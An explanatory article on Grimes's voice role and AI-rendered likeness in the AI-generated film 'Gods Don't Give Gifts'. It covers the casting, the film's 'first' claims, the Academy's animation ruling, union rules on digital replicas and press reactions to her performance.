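# Grimes in the AI film "Gods Don't Give Gifts" and her record with AI art

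## Grimes and the film: the background

Grimes is the stage name of Claire Boucher, a Canadian musician and record producer. In 2026 she took a small speaking part in "Gods Don't Give Gifts", a science fiction film whose images were all made with generative AI. Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing examples and produces new images, video, sound or text. Grimes recorded the lines of a female character, and the software generated the character's face and movement, as Popular AI reported in *Grimes is starring in an AI-generated movie* (2026).

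Grimes's character, the aristocrat Zayinth Alda, has her likeness. A likeness is a person's recognisable face, body or voice, and anyone else who wants to use it may need that person's permission. Alda's appearance is a digital replica, a computer-made copy of how an identifiable real person looks or sounds. Her voice is not a replica, because audiences hear a take that Grimes recorded. The filmmakers therefore didn't need a voice clone, an AI model trained on recordings of one person that can produce speech or singing that person never performed. If the director, Zack London, had given Alda an invented face, she would have been a synthetic performer, a computer-made character who looks human but copies no identifiable person.

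Three years earlier, Grimes had done almost the reverse by inviting strangers to sing through a clone of her voice in return for half the royalties. Fable, the company that produced the film, suggested in its press release that more productions would adopt the film's approach of pairing a real actor's voice with an AI-rendered likeness, according to gen-ai.news' *Grimes is going to star in an AI movie* (2026).

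Grimes performed for the film only at a microphone, but some of the coverage is confused about this. Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) says she makes "a brief physical appearance", which would imply that she was filmed on a set. This is almost certainly a mistake. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) reports that AI created every image in the film, and on the day the casting was announced, mxdwn Movies' *AI-Generated Movie Includes Performance By Grimes* (2026) described her cameo as completely generated. Inquisitr, which produces its stories with AI tools, was condensing other outlets' reporting. In Stereogum's *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film To Screen* (2026), Tom Breihan wondered whether a cameo in an AI film means turning up to perform or just agreeing to let somebody type your name into a prompt.

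### The musician

Boucher comes from Vancouver and started releasing music as Grimes in Montreal around 2010. She writes, sings and produces most of her records herself, which is still unusual for a pop singer. "Visions" (2012) made her well known and won a Juno, Canada's main music award, for electronic album of the year. "Art Angels" (2015) and "Miss Anthropocene" (2020) followed. She has been known more for critical praise and a large online following than for regular hit singles. The size of that following is hard to determine. Takahashi (2026), in *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters*, credits her with over four billion "views and streams", which combines video and audio. She has three children with her former partner Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

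### The film

Zack London makes short science fiction videos with AI and posts them under the name Gossip Goblin. He has more than 1.5 million followers on Instagram, and his admirers include the director Daniel Kwan, according to Inquisitr. "Gods Don't Give Gifts" is his first full-length film. He wrote it with Jacob Batchelor (AceShowbiz, *Zack London's Sci-Fi Horror Anthology 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'*, 2026).

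Fable, which some outlets call Fable Studio or Fable Studios, describes itself as an AI storytelling company. Edward Saatchi is its chief executive. Its other well-known project is an AI restoration of "The Magnificent Ambersons", the 1942 Orson Welles film that its studio cut heavily before release. Saatchi told Takahashi that he ran an AI film festival in 2022 and concluded then that artistic vision would be the only thing that mattered once everybody had access to the tools. Saatchi had worked with London for some time before telling him that the field was mature enough for a feature.

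The film is an anthology of four linked stories. London sets them in what the film's website calls the "Second Cycle of Humanity", a future that has embraced transhumanism, the project of using technology to push people beyond the limits of the human body and mind. London says his characters use strange tools to satisfy primal needs, and that body and mind drift apart as they do so. In one episode, a man and a mollusc fight to the death in a virtual world. Inquisitr describes the setting as a declining Earth on its way to extinction, but London says there is no apocalyptic turning point and the world "just bumbles onwards".

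Alda is a customer who goes down to the slums of a place called East Cinder to see a dealer in "dreamspools". According to the publicity, she is also the niece of the man who invented the "Substrate Migration Protocol", a phrase that left Breihan staring at the sentence for several minutes. In transhumanist writing, a "substrate" is usually the physical stuff that a mind runs on, so the uncle has presumably found a way to move minds out of bodies. A computer-made body with a human voice suits that story fairly well, whether or not London meant it that way. He does admit to a broader irony, having told CBS News that the film is fairly critical of technology and AI, and that he and his colleagues know they are using AI to make the criticism.

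AI made all of the film's visuals, but people made most of its sound. London told CBS News that the voices and music are human, and that about 31 people worked 60-hour weeks for a year on the film. That would come to more than 90,000 hours, though it would be surprising if all 31 had kept up that pace throughout. The figures have been widely repeated, including in bdnews24.com's *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026), but London remains the only source. He has a reason to stress the labour, since he is answering the suspicion that he "clicked a button and out came a movie".

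The crew's working method, which Popular AI summarises from coverage of a making-of documentary, gives him some support. Before generating a shot, the crew knows where the camera will go and what the character wants. They prepare visual references, plan the actors' movements and record the voice performance. They then write the prompt, the text instruction from which the software generates footage. They may discard a version over a mistimed gesture or a glance in the wrong direction. If the footage will not match the recorded voice, the editor, Razvan Ilinca, recuts the picture or the sound. The voice cast includes Grimes, Ben Kersley, Sam Dale and Victor Tapia, and Marian Balan made sound effects. London prefers to compare AI to computer-generated imagery, calling it a new form of CGI that lets him do things he could not otherwise afford.

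### The release

News of Grimes's casting came out on 5 November 2026. The film was then due to open in American cinemas on 4 December. The release plan was modelled on that of "Iron Lung", the horror film that the YouTuber Mark Fischbach distributed himself and turned into a hit. Saatchi told Takahashi that the trailer had 16 million views across platforms. The idea was clearly that an online audience of that size might buy tickets without a studio's marketing.

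The film kept its December date only in Los Angeles, where it opened on 4 December and plays until 10 December. Popular AI found it on the schedule of a single cinema, the Laemmle NoHo 7 in North Hollywood. Inquisitr calls this a qualifying run, a short booking a distributor arranges so that a film can compete for awards. Seven days is the minimum that the Academy, which gives out the Oscars, normally requires, although by then it had ruled the film out of its animated feature category. The wide release follows on 22 January 2027. AceShowbiz's *Zack London's Gods Don't Give Gifts Gets New Trailer* (2026) presents that as a new date, and gives a running time of 107 minutes and an R rating, which in the United States means that under-17s need an adult with them.

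The film's January screening locations are not all decided yet. Fans can vote for their town on Gossip Goblin's screening request page, *Bring Gods Don't Give Gifts to your city*, and the filmmakers promise to consider the places with the most votes first.

### Is it the first?

Almost everyone who writes about the film calls it a first, but they disagree on what kind. Takahashi calls it the first AI film to come to theaters, and CBS News calls it the "first-ever major theatrical release of a fully AI feature". Neither specifies a country. Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, limits the claim to the United States, and Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don't Give Gifts* (2026) limits it further to a "general" release there. Breihan, the most careful of them, notes that AI films have screened in other countries and says this one is "apparently" the first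 to get a US theatrical release.

The claim is false if it doesn't specify a country. "San Xing Dui", a 100-minute science fiction thriller, opened in China and Malaysia on 23 October 2026, six weeks before London's film. According to Zhang (2026), in *China's first AI-made feature film seeks to offer audiences something original*, it was the first fully AI-generated feature to get a release permit from the China Film Administration. Bona Film Group, whose producer Jiang Defu also worked on the war epic "The Battle at Lake Changjin II", made it over two years with a team of just under 100 and more than 1.2 million base images. Bona had first wanted to shoot the story with actors, but gave up when the budget reached 800 to 900 million yuan, or roughly $120 million to $135 million. The AI version cost $1.5 million. Four days after the opening, Ganglani (2026) reported in *China's first AI-generated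 film to get a theatrical release flops* that it had taken only about $180,000.

It is hard to see how the word "major" could make CBS News right. A film from an established studio, with a permit from the national regulator and openings in two countries, is a bigger release than a one-week run in North Hollywood, even if it sold few tickets.

"Hell Grind" is a weaker rival than its publicity implied. Several headlines in May 2026 wrongly said that this 95-minute AI film about thieves and demons had premiered at the Cannes Film Festival. Ruimy (2026), in *'Hell Grind'*, explains that outside organisers showed it at an industry event in the town, and that it then went to the market where buyers look for films to distribute. Bleasdale, who was invited, treats the episode as a familiar publicist's trick in *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie*. A trade screening in France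 also does not affect a claim about American cinemas. The production figures need some caution too, because they come from Alex Mashrabov, the founder of Higgsfield AI, whose software the film advertises. He says a team of 15 made the film in two weeks for $500,000.

"Dreams of Violets" comes much closer. The brothers Ash and Pooya Koosha made this 75-minute dramatisation of the January 2026 massacre of Iranian civilians for about $2,000, and every image and person in it is AI-generated, according to *In a First, a $2,000 AI Film Grabs Spotlight*. It was scheduled to premiere at the Tribeca Festival in New York on 10 June 2026, and Fstoppers' *AI Studio Made Its Own Odyssey* confirms that the screening went ahead. An American festival audience had seen a fully AI-generated feature six months before London's film opened. The Kooshas' company, Fountain 0, makes an even more qualified claim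 than London's in *"Dreams of Violets" to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival*, calling the film the first feature-length, live-action film completely generated by AI that a major festival had accepted. "Live-action" here can only refer to the look, since nobody filmed anything. London's claim still holds only because a festival screening is different from a commercial booking.

AI features are older than any of these. On the page for his AI-made anime feature *DreadClub*, Hooroo Jackson says he made the whole film alone between February and July 2024, for $405, from more than 17,000 AI images. He dates the premiere to 3 and 4 July of that year and the commercial release, with a streaming licence and a Blu-ray, to 26 July. These details come from Jackson himself, but they support Breihan's use of "apparently". Almost anyone can hire a cinema screen for an evening, and such small bookings leave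 few records, so nobody can easily prove that no AI feature had sold a ticket in an American cinema before December 2026.

"Fully AI" is accurate for the film's images but not for its voices or music, as London insists. As far as reporters have been able to tell, "Gods Don't Give Gifts" is the first feature with entirely AI-generated images to get an ordinary commercial run in the United States. So far that run consists of one week in Los Angeles. Words like "major" and "general" describe what London and Fable hope will happen on 22 January.

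## How Grimes was cast and what she recorded

Grimes got the part through X, where she followed Gossip Goblin and wrote that she was excited by some of his AI clips. London asked whether she wanted to star in one of his projects, and she said yes. *Grimes Shows Off Her Acting Chops in New AI Movie* (Dellinger, 2026) takes this account from the trade paper Variety and links to the two posts. Based on the posting times encoded in their ID numbers, both went up on 16 March 2026, London's about 15 minutes after hers.

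The film was probably well under way by then. London says his team worked on it for a year, and AceShowbiz reported its running time and R rating on 7 October. The American ratings board normally watches a finished film before rating it. If the film was finished by early October, work would have started around autumn 2025, so Grimes seems to have joined about halfway through. She most likely recorded her lines between mid-March and the end of the summer.

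These dates help with a disagreement about where her character came from. Takahashi quotes London as saying "we created the character of Zayinth Alda for her", but Dellinger and Popular AI, both relying on Variety, report that London and his co-writer Jacob Batchelor rewrote an existing role around her. The rewrite is more plausible, because a director halfway through a year's work would already have had a script, and the Variety version includes details that someone would be unlikely to invent, such as the accent that the character lost. London's line comes from a statement welcoming a celebrity to the cast, so he may have been speaking loosely and meant only that Alda's name and personality were new.

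### Alda and the clip

The publicity calls Alda a "disaffected NiiroCore aristocrat" and names her inventor uncle as Caen Halvorith. It doesn't explain NiiroCore, which sounds like a company. The synopsis that AceShowbiz published in October helps explain her errand in the slums. In the film's world, people can transfer consciousness between bodies and trade memories, and death is no longer final. A "dreamspool" is presumably something similar, an experience that a rich customer can buy.

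In the filmmakers' clip, Alda tears into the dealer, then stalks off with a hulking, faceless guard. AceShowbiz's *Grimes Voices Zayinth Alda in AI-Generated Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) dates the clip to Friday 6 November, but Dellinger had embedded it in his article the afternoon before, so it came out with the casting news. Around the same time, Grimes began appearing on the film's digital billboards in Times Square. London's invitation had been public on X since March, but the filmmakers saved the announcement until a month before the planned opening, when it could sell tickets.

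Outlets disagree about how big the part is. Takahashi writes in his headline that Grimes stars in the film, but his article says only that she is "part of the cast". Popular AI also uses "starring" in its headline, but its article calls the part a cameo. Dellinger and mxdwn Movies call it a cameo too. "Cameo" would be the obvious choice, except that the October synopsis gives each of the four stories a main character: a scientist obsessed with the next stage of human evolution, an android chasing a single warm memory, a fighter caught in a rigged game, and "a jaded aristocrat desperate to ...".

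That sounds a lot like Alda. She is an aristocrat, "disaffected" is close to "jaded", and someone seeking one last experience of awe might plausibly visit a dealer in dreams. If Alda is the main character of that story, Grimes has the lead role in roughly a quarter of the film, which is more than a cameo.

Grimes's character, Alda, is probably not the bored aristocrat in the synopsis. The publicity doesn't link the two, and it doesn't mention a leading role for Grimes, which would have made a much better announcement than a cameo. The story could easily include two bored aristocrats.

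### At the microphone

Popular AI, again following Variety, reports that Grimes recorded her lines at home in Los Angeles while London joined remotely from Stockholm and the editor and the sound engineer worked from Romania, ten hours ahead of her.

London's team sometimes records in person. AInauten's *'There are no rules'*, a summary of a profile of Gossip Goblin, describes an actor, a director and a composer squeezing into a tiny booth in Stockholm to record a voiceover for their next release. But remote recording is common for voice work, and the director can still ask for another take. It was also the obvious arrangement for a musician who produces most of her own records on her own equipment.

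The recording let Grimes control the delivery. Popular AI points out that she could stretch a word, stress a syllable or cut a line short. The crew could have skipped the session, since a clone of her voice had existed since 2023. The filmmakers say that her vocal performance is not AI-generated, according to AceShowbiz. Nobody outside the production has checked this, but it would be odd for a director, an editor and a sound engineer to sit in on a recording they didn't intend to use. mxdwn Movies was therefore wrong to describe the cameo as completely generated, since only the picture was.

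The rewrite also dropped the role's British accent. Dellinger says this makes Alda the only character in the film without one, which he thinks breaks the world a little. She may not be the only one, because he also mentions that the American YouTuber Mike Majlak appears alongside her, in a role he doesn't specify. Unless Majlak put on an accent or has no lines, his character doesn't have a British accent either.

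Alda's mechanical-looking mask is the only part of the film's look that Grimes is reported to have helped design. It isn't clear whether she sketched it or commented on other people's drawings. For the rest of Alda's appearance, she let the filmmakers use her likeness, and London and her spokesperson say she wasn't paid for it.

The session at home is further evidence against Inquisitr's report of a "brief physical appearance" by Grimes. Dellinger, working from the Variety report, concluded that she was never on screen herself. Most likely, Inquisitr's source mentioned her face appearing in the film, and Inquisitr's software or editors misread this as footage of her.

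### From the voice to the picture

The making-of documentary covers the whole film, but it helps explain how the crew turned a recording made in Los Angeles into the scene where Alda storms out of a slum. In it, Alexandru Mihai, who led the animation, describes how the crew plans each shot before generating anything. For Alda's scene, someone would have had to decide where the dealer and the guard stood and when she would turn to go. The crew's reference images presumably included pictures of Grimes, since the software had to produce a face that viewers would recognise, but nobody has described those images.

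The crew records the voice before writing the prompt, so Grimes had some influence over images she didn't help make. The software's footage of Alda had to match the length, rhythm and anger of the lines Grimes had already recorded. If she dragged out an insult, Alda's mouth had to keep moving until the insult ended.

Conventional animation works in a similar order. Popular AI compares the method with Pixar's "Luca", for which animators posed the characters to add expressions and gestures to an argument. A Pixar animator decides on a raised eyebrow and builds it, and the studio could presumably identify that animator. London's crew, by contrast, doesn't make expressions by hand, though it can reject bad ones as often as it likes.

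This makes it hard to say who created the look that Alda gives the dealer before she leaves. Grimes didn't perform it, as far as anyone has reported. Some AI video tools can copy an actor's expressions from a recording of the actor's face, so the look might be hers if the crew used one. But no account of the session mentions a camera, and Popular AI credits the software with both the face and the movement. Someone wrote a prompt asking for something like that look, and someone, possibly a different person, approved the version that was kept. The documentary doesn't describe Alda's movements shot by shot, and Popular AI found that the credits don't settle the question either.

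Grimes's voice may not be exactly as she recorded it, because Ilinca, the editor, sometimes recuts the sound to match the footage. He could have shortened a pause in her tirade or moved a line to match Alda's mouth movements, though these edits wouldn't change how she says each word.

All this took far more work than the recording did. If London's figures are right, his crew worked for more than three days on each finished minute. According to PJ's Newsletter, which interviewed him, his earlier 20-minute short "The Patchwright" took four months, or about six days a minute, and he had already been making two or three episodes a week set in the same world for 11 months.

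## Consent, pay and whether the role counts as acting

Grimes let the filmmakers use her face for free. Popular AI, citing Variety, reports that both London and Grimes's spokesperson say so. They speak for opposite sides of the deal, so it is probably true. In 2023, by contrast, she wanted half the royalties from anyone who released a song with a clone of her voice.

Her spokesperson's statement covers only her likeness. It isn't public whether she got a fee for the recording session, a share of the takings or nothing. If she had done the whole job for free, the spokesperson could simply have said so, which faintly suggests that Fable paid her something for the voice work.

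The terms for any further use of her face also aren't public. They presumably cover advertising, since she appeared on the billboards in Times Square, but it is less clear whether they cover a sequel. London has set stories in the same world for years, and his crew can already generate an Alda whom viewers will recognise as Grimes. Popular AI asks whether an actor in that position gets another say and another fee when the producer wants a new scene.

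London's need for Grimes's voice may protect her better than the permission she gave. If Alda speaks in another film, he would have to ask Grimes to record the new lines, hire an imitator or use a voice clone, which would contradict his claim that people perform all the voices. He could put a silent Alda in the background without doing any of this, and only the terms of the agreement could stop him.

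### The animation ruling

In October, Cartoon Contender relayed Variety's report that Fable would submit the film for the Best Animated Feature Oscar, with billboards and advance screenings for Academy members. Cartoon Contender asked in its headline whether the film was eligible.

On 23 November the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences published its list of 38 eligible animated features, the longest ever (Loving, 2026, *Oscars Animated Race Includes Record-Breaking 38 Entries*). The list includes "Toy Story 5" and "Paw Patrol: The Dino Movie" but not "Gods Don't Give Gifts", and it gives no reasons for omissions (Academy, 2026, *99th Academy Awards*). According to Popular AI, which cites Animation World Network's account of an IndieWire report, a committee of the Academy's animation branch decided that the film was not animation as the rules define it.

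The current rules, as quoted by Popular AI, define animation in terms of creating movement "by any human means". Two years earlier, the Academy's *Special Rules for the Animated Feature Film Award* (2024) used a more technical definition, which required filmmakers to create the movement and the characters' performances with a frame-by-frame technique. Motion capture, which transfers an actor's recorded movements to a digital character, did not count as animation by itself.

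London's film would probably have failed the older test as well, because AI video tools usually generate a whole clip from a prompt, and nobody decides where Alda's hand should be in each frame. Under the newer wording, the committee had to decide whether people had created her movement at all.

The committee's decision seems right on this point, even if the film took all the hours that London claims, because choosing between generated versions is closer to directing than to animating. There is still a decent argument that the crew's work counts as animating, since they planned each shot, wrote the prompts and threw out the versions they disliked, and "any human means" is a broad phrase. Animators have also let computers work out some kinds of movement for decades, such as the swing of a coat or the jostling of a crowd, but in those films a person still poses the main characters.

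Saatchi and London said they planned to appeal, El Khyat (2026) reported on 26 November in *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race*. Saatchi also gave Screen Daily a milder statement, saying that it is up to the Academy where AI fits and that "we respect their decisions", as quoted by Camp (2026) in *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*. That statement is compatible with an appeal, but there is no report that they filed one, and Camp treated the ruling as settled on 6 December.

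Saatchi still calls the film "animation" when the team presents it to cinemas. According to Inquisitr, he told The Hollywood Reporter that the word feels more natural there and that the first job is to make cinema owners comfortable. "So we're calling it animation," he said. That is a sales decision, and the Academy's definition doesn't affect how cinemas describe the film on their websites.

The ruling also closed only one category. The Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, which covered the previous year's awards, introduced a clause stating that generative AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination" and that voters should consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. PetaPixel's *The Oscar Must Go to a Human for Performances and Writing* (2026) confirms that the clause still stands. The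 film could therefore compete in other categories if Fable filed a general entry by the 12 November deadline, but it is unclear whether Fable did. A general entry would explain why the Los Angeles booking went ahead as a qualifying run after the animated category had closed, though Fable may simply have kept an existing booking.

### Did Grimes act?

The Academy changed its acting rule this year too. Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limit eligibility to roles credited in the film's legal billing and "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". Legal billing is roughly the credits that a production has formally agreed to give. The Academy can also ask for more information about how a film used AI and who the human authors were.

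Reporters quickly found examples of what the rule would exclude. NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) named Tilly Norwood, an AI-created "actress" from the company Particle6, whose Instagram account had said in March that she couldn't wait to go to the Oscars. The Independent's *Oscars cracking down on AI in latest awards update* (2026) cited Val Kilmer, who died before he could act in a forthcoming film by Coerte Voorhees and whose performance in it is AI-generated.

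Grimes is a harder case because she is alive, agreed to the role and spoke the lines. Consent is no obstacle, and the billing is a formality that Fable controls. She could also show that she performed the voice, since the crew heard her and should have the original recording. The difficulty is the word "roles", because the Academy would have to decide whether someone who supplies a character's voice, but not the face or movement, has performed the role.

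Voice actors are the obvious precedent in her favour, since an actor in a Pixar film doesn't move the character either. The Academy has never nominated anybody for a purely vocal performance, but its new rule doesn't exclude voice work. It is not clear why a recorded voice should count as acting when animators supply the body but not when software does.

The reply is that Pixar's animators are human, so people perform the whole role, even if only one gets the credit. The Academy's 2024 definition supports this view, because it treated a cartoon character's performance as the product of the animation technique as well as the voice actor. Part of Alda's performance did not come from a human, so she is further from ordinary acting than Gollum in "The Lord of the Rings", for whom Andy Serkis supplied the voice and the movements that the effects artists worked from.

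Both readings fit the text of the rule. The Academy wrote it with wholly artificial performers in mind and seems not to have considered partly artificial ones. Popular AI also concludes that the animation ruling doesn't settle how the Academy would assess such a role. A ruling that nobody animated Alda in the Academy's sense leaves open whether anyone acted her, though it weakens any claim that humans created her movements.

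This is unlikely to affect whether Grimes is nominated for an award, because voters rarely reward cameos in science fiction anthologies. It will matter when a well-known actor records a leading role from home and a studio generates the rest of the performance.

### The union contract

American actors get most of their protection over consent and pay from SAG-AFTRA, the screen performers' union, rather than from the Academy, which only decides who can win prizes. The union negotiates a standard contract with the AMPTP, which bargains for the major studios. The two sides agreed on a new version on 2 May 2026, covering films, scripted primetime drama, streaming and new media, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). Union members approved it with 91.4% of the vote, Screen Daily reports. It runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030 and raises minimum rates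 by 3% a year, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

The 2026 contract treats digital replicas and synthetic performers differently. Its rules for replicas build on the 2023 contract, which required a producer to get the actor's consent to a reasonably specific description of the planned use. If the actor physically took part in making the replica, for instance by standing in a scanner during a job, the producer owed the actor pay for the days that the replica's scenes would otherwise have taken. If the producer built the replica from existing pictures or recordings, the two sides negotiated the pay, with no set minimum. The 2026 contract adds a ban on certain uses of replicas, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*.

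Alda doesn't fit neatly into either kind of replica. Grimes worked on the film, but only with her voice, and the crew probably built her face from existing pictures. On a production under the contract, she could perhaps have agreed to no pay for a replica made that way. If her recording session made it the first kind, the producer would have owed her for the shooting days she skipped, and providing her likeness for free would have been a problem.

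The rules are stricter for synthetic performers, which TheWrap describes as created "completely from generative AI". Producers state in the agreement that they don't intend to put one in a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value" to the film. According to insiders cited in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the two sides never defined that phrase. But a producer must show that the synthetic performer would add such value compared with both a union actor and a digital replica of one. If the producer and the union can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human actor would have earned in the part.

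A studio under this contract would therefore find it easier to use a replica of Grimes's face than to invent one for Alda. It would need her consent and an agreed price, but it wouldn't have to argue that an artificial character improved the film. This is sensible if the aim is to make a real person part of the deal, but it also favours actors whose likenesses producers want. An unknown actor who might have played Alda on set gets nothing if the rule leads the producer to use a celebrity's replica.

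The film's other characters are harder to classify because most of them presumably have invented faces and human voices. If "completely" has its usual meaning, characters with human voices don't count as synthetic, and these aren't replicas either. A producer could then generate an entire on-screen cast and avoid the stricter test by hiring people to voice it.

None of this applies to "Gods Don't Give Gifts" unless its producers signed a union contract, and there is no public confirmation that they did. They probably didn't, because Fable is a startup and much of the work took place in Europe, outside the union's usual territory. Even if they did, Grimes may have recorded her lines before 1 July, when the 2023 contract was still in force.

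### Paid days

The worry behind these rules is that an actor who once spent several days on a set will now spend an afternoon at a microphone. Popular AI says a producer who can generate the physical part of a role may book fewer days. To shoot Alda's scene conventionally, for example, London would have needed Grimes, someone to play the dealer, a large person to play the guard and probably some extras to fill the slum, along with make-up artists and a camera crew. The film still needed an actor to voice the dealer, but it didn't need anyone to perform on camera.

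London and Saatchi answer that they employed people as voice actors and crew. Saatchi told The Hollywood Reporter that his message to sceptical cinema owners is "this is human-made", with a human story and a human team, Inquisitr reports. This is a good answer to the charge that somebody made the film just by pressing a button, but a weaker one to the actors' complaint, because the work being lost is on camera and the film used actors only for their voices.

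London could make a better reply. If he could never have afforded to make the film any other way, as he suggests, then it took no work from actors and gave some to the voice cast. That is probably true of a first feature by someone who made his name on Instagram. The argument would be much less convincing from a studio that could pay for the set but chose not to.

Popular AI is right that one film can't show how many jobs will change. The terms Grimes accepted are also a poor guide for other actors. She has a music career, an online following and her own reasons for wanting to be in an AI film, so she could afford to give away the use of her face. An actor who lives on day rates would be giving away the part of the job that brings the most paid days.

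## What the press said about her performance

Almost nobody in the press has assessed Grimes's acting. Most of the articles about her came out on 5 November, when the filmmakers announced her casting and journalists had only a press release, a trailer and one clip of her scene. The film opened on 4 December, and two days later Camp looked for critics' reviews and found none.

### The casting news

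Cheng in TheWrap and Takahashi in GamesBeat both published at exactly noon Eastern time, which suggests an embargo, where publicists share news early and journalists agree to hold it until a set time. Tom Breihan followed 12 minutes later with *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film* (2026) in Stereogum. Dellinger published in Gizmodo that afternoon. mxdwn Movies came last and linked to Breihan's post as its source for the announcement. Much of this coverage is therefore a reaction to the same few sentences of publicity.

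The warmest praise came from the director, London, who said in a statement that Takahashi quotes that he was excited to have Grimes on board and couldn't wait for audiences "to see her performance". He had just cast her, so his praise is not good evidence of how good she is. Software generated everything audiences will see of her, so her performance is something they will hear.

The Verge also covered the casting. In its summary of that report, gen-ai.news says the film differs notably from fully synthetic ones because it combines a real spoken performance with an AI-rendered body. It adds that established performers have mostly avoided AI films, partly because of unresolved questions about consent, pay and credit, and that Grimes's active participation gives this one some credibility. This praise is for the arrangement rather than the quality of her performance.

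Breihan was much less impressed. He began by complaining that people with money keep believing, despite overwhelming evidence, that anyone wants to watch AI-generated movies, and said readers would not be shocked to learn that Grimes was involved. He wrote that the trailer made him want to call in sick and lie down. After embedding the clip of her scene, he wrote "Cinema!" and asked whether AI had enhanced her acting or whether she was "just *that good*".

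He was plainly being sarcastic, and this is the closest any of these writers came to calling her performance bad. But he doesn't mention a line, a tone of voice or a gesture, so it isn't clear whether he was mocking Grimes's delivery, the face the software gave her, the script or the whole project.

In his headline, Dellinger writes that Grimes shows off her acting chops, then adds "Or Does She?" He thinks the film is cynical and creatively bankrupt, and says it "seems to have worked Grimes in with a couple of new prompts". He is complaining about how much she did, and doesn't say whether she did it well.

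Variety, IndieWire, Billboard and Forbes also reported on the casting or showed the clip. Dellinger and Popular AI took their account of the recording from Variety, and Dellinger used IndieWire for the Oscar campaign. Neither repeats any opinion of her acting from those outlets, which is unsurprising because casting stories rarely include reviews.

### The jokes and the record

Breihan's question about whether a cameo in an AI film requires any performing was fair when he asked it, because he had linked to an earlier Variety article about the film and the details of Grimes's recording session appeared in a different one. She did have to perform, though at a microphone in her home and not, as he put it, in front of a camera.

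His alternative theory was that she only had to approve the cameo and let someone type her name into a prompt. That is wrong about the voice but fairly close for the picture. Grimes approved the use of her face, and someone wrote prompts to generate it, although the crew probably relied more on reference pictures than on her name.

There is no evidence that AI altered Grimes's voice, but it did more than enhance the rest of her acting, because it produced Alda's whole body. This makes it hard to say who deserves any ridicule of the clip. If Alda's face looks stiff, the software or whoever approved the footage is to blame. Grimes is responsible only for how the lines sound, and London was directing her when she delivered them.

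Dellinger's remark about the prompts is harder to excuse, because his own article contradicts it. One paragraph earlier, he reports that the filmmakers rewrote the character to suit Grimes's personality and that she recorded her lines at home. She also helped design Alda's mask. Even for the pictures, "a couple" of prompts is probably far too low, because the crew discards footage if a character glances in the wrong direction.

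Dellinger's comparison holds up better. He set the film against "Wildwood", a stop-motion feature that he expected it to compete with for the animation Oscar and that he says took hundreds of artists nearly two decades. London claims about 31 people and one year. Those numbers are higher than Dellinger's joke implies, but still far lower than the ones he gives for "Wildwood".

mxdwn Movies contradicted itself in a similar way. Two paragraphs after its mistaken line about a completely generated cameo, it wrote that her voice was the one part AI had not generated. The article also reports that London approached Grimes through mutual acquaintances, which is hard to square with the exchange on X that anybody can look up, unless the acquaintances came in afterwards.

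### Acting, or AI films in general

Much of the apparent criticism of Grimes is about AI films in general. Breihan argues that people don't want them, citing Steven Soderbergh's documentary about John Lennon, for which Soderbergh experimented with AI and which critics savaged at Cannes. Dellinger cites the Chinese AI feature that flopped in October. Neither example concerns how Grimes delivers her lines, and they aren't very strong evidence about London's film either. A festival audience's dislike of a documentary is a poor guide to demand for science fiction, and the Chinese film didn't have a director with a large following for this kind of video.

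Dellinger's better argument is about acting. He compares London with other YouTubers whose films reached cinemas this year and says they "actually made something", with real actors, cameras, sets and costumes. Inde Navarrette became a breakout star in one of those films, Curry Barker's "Obsession", because audiences responded to her performance. Dellinger asks what the equivalent would be for an AI film, and how a completely fabricated star could host "Saturday Night Live".

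This is a real problem for a film whose characters are all invented. If viewers fall for a face that belongs to nobody, no actor builds a career from it, and the voice actor may remain unknown. That could well happen to the other voice actors in London's film, whose faces presumably don't appear.

Grimes is a poor example of the problem, though, because her character has the face and voice of a real person who could host a television programme. She has already been on "Saturday Night Live", playing Princess Peach in a sketch when Musk hosted in 2021. Dellinger is also only partly right about what London did without. The film used no sets, cameras or costume department, but Camp lists voice actors, composers, editors, animators and foley artists, who make sound effects by hand, among the people who worked on it.

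### What anyone heard in her delivery

A few descriptions of the clip give some idea of what Grimes's acting conveys. mxdwn Movies took Alda to be "some kind of pompous, wealthy aristocrat", dressed in a skeletal style. The word "aristocrat" came from the press release, but the release called her disaffected, not pompous, so the writer must have got the pomposity from the clip. Popular AI likewise describes Alda as tearing into the dealer, although the publicity says only that she visits him.

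Two writers who watched the same clip both saw the character as haughty and angry. If that is what London wanted, the scene works at a basic level. It is harder to tell how much of this is due to Grimes, because almost anybody would sound angry reading the script's insult aloud, and the generated face and the way the character stalks off must add to the effect.

Popular AI also writes that the voice, the face and the movement play "as one performance". The remark is part of a point about credit, but it is also a mild compliment, because badly matched sound and picture would have spoiled the effect. The crew deserve at least as much of that compliment as Grimes, since they had to fit Alda's mouth to an existing recording.

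The only specific criticism is Dellinger's complaint that Alda has no British accent. London and his co-writer chose to leave the accent out, so the complaint doesn't show whether Grimes could have done one.

Grimes had done little acting before this film. mxdwn Movies calls it her first movie appearance. She had voiced the pop star Lizzy Wizzy in the 2020 video game "Cyberpunk 2077", but nobody writing about London's film has compared the two parts.

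### Her name in the marketing

The press wrote more about why the filmmakers wanted Grimes than about her performance. In his headline, Cheng wrote that they hope a YouTube following "and Grimes" will help the film break out. He sees the film as a test of how receptive audiences are to AI-generated movies, and he describes younger audiences' strong resistance to even the idea of them as a serious obstacle.

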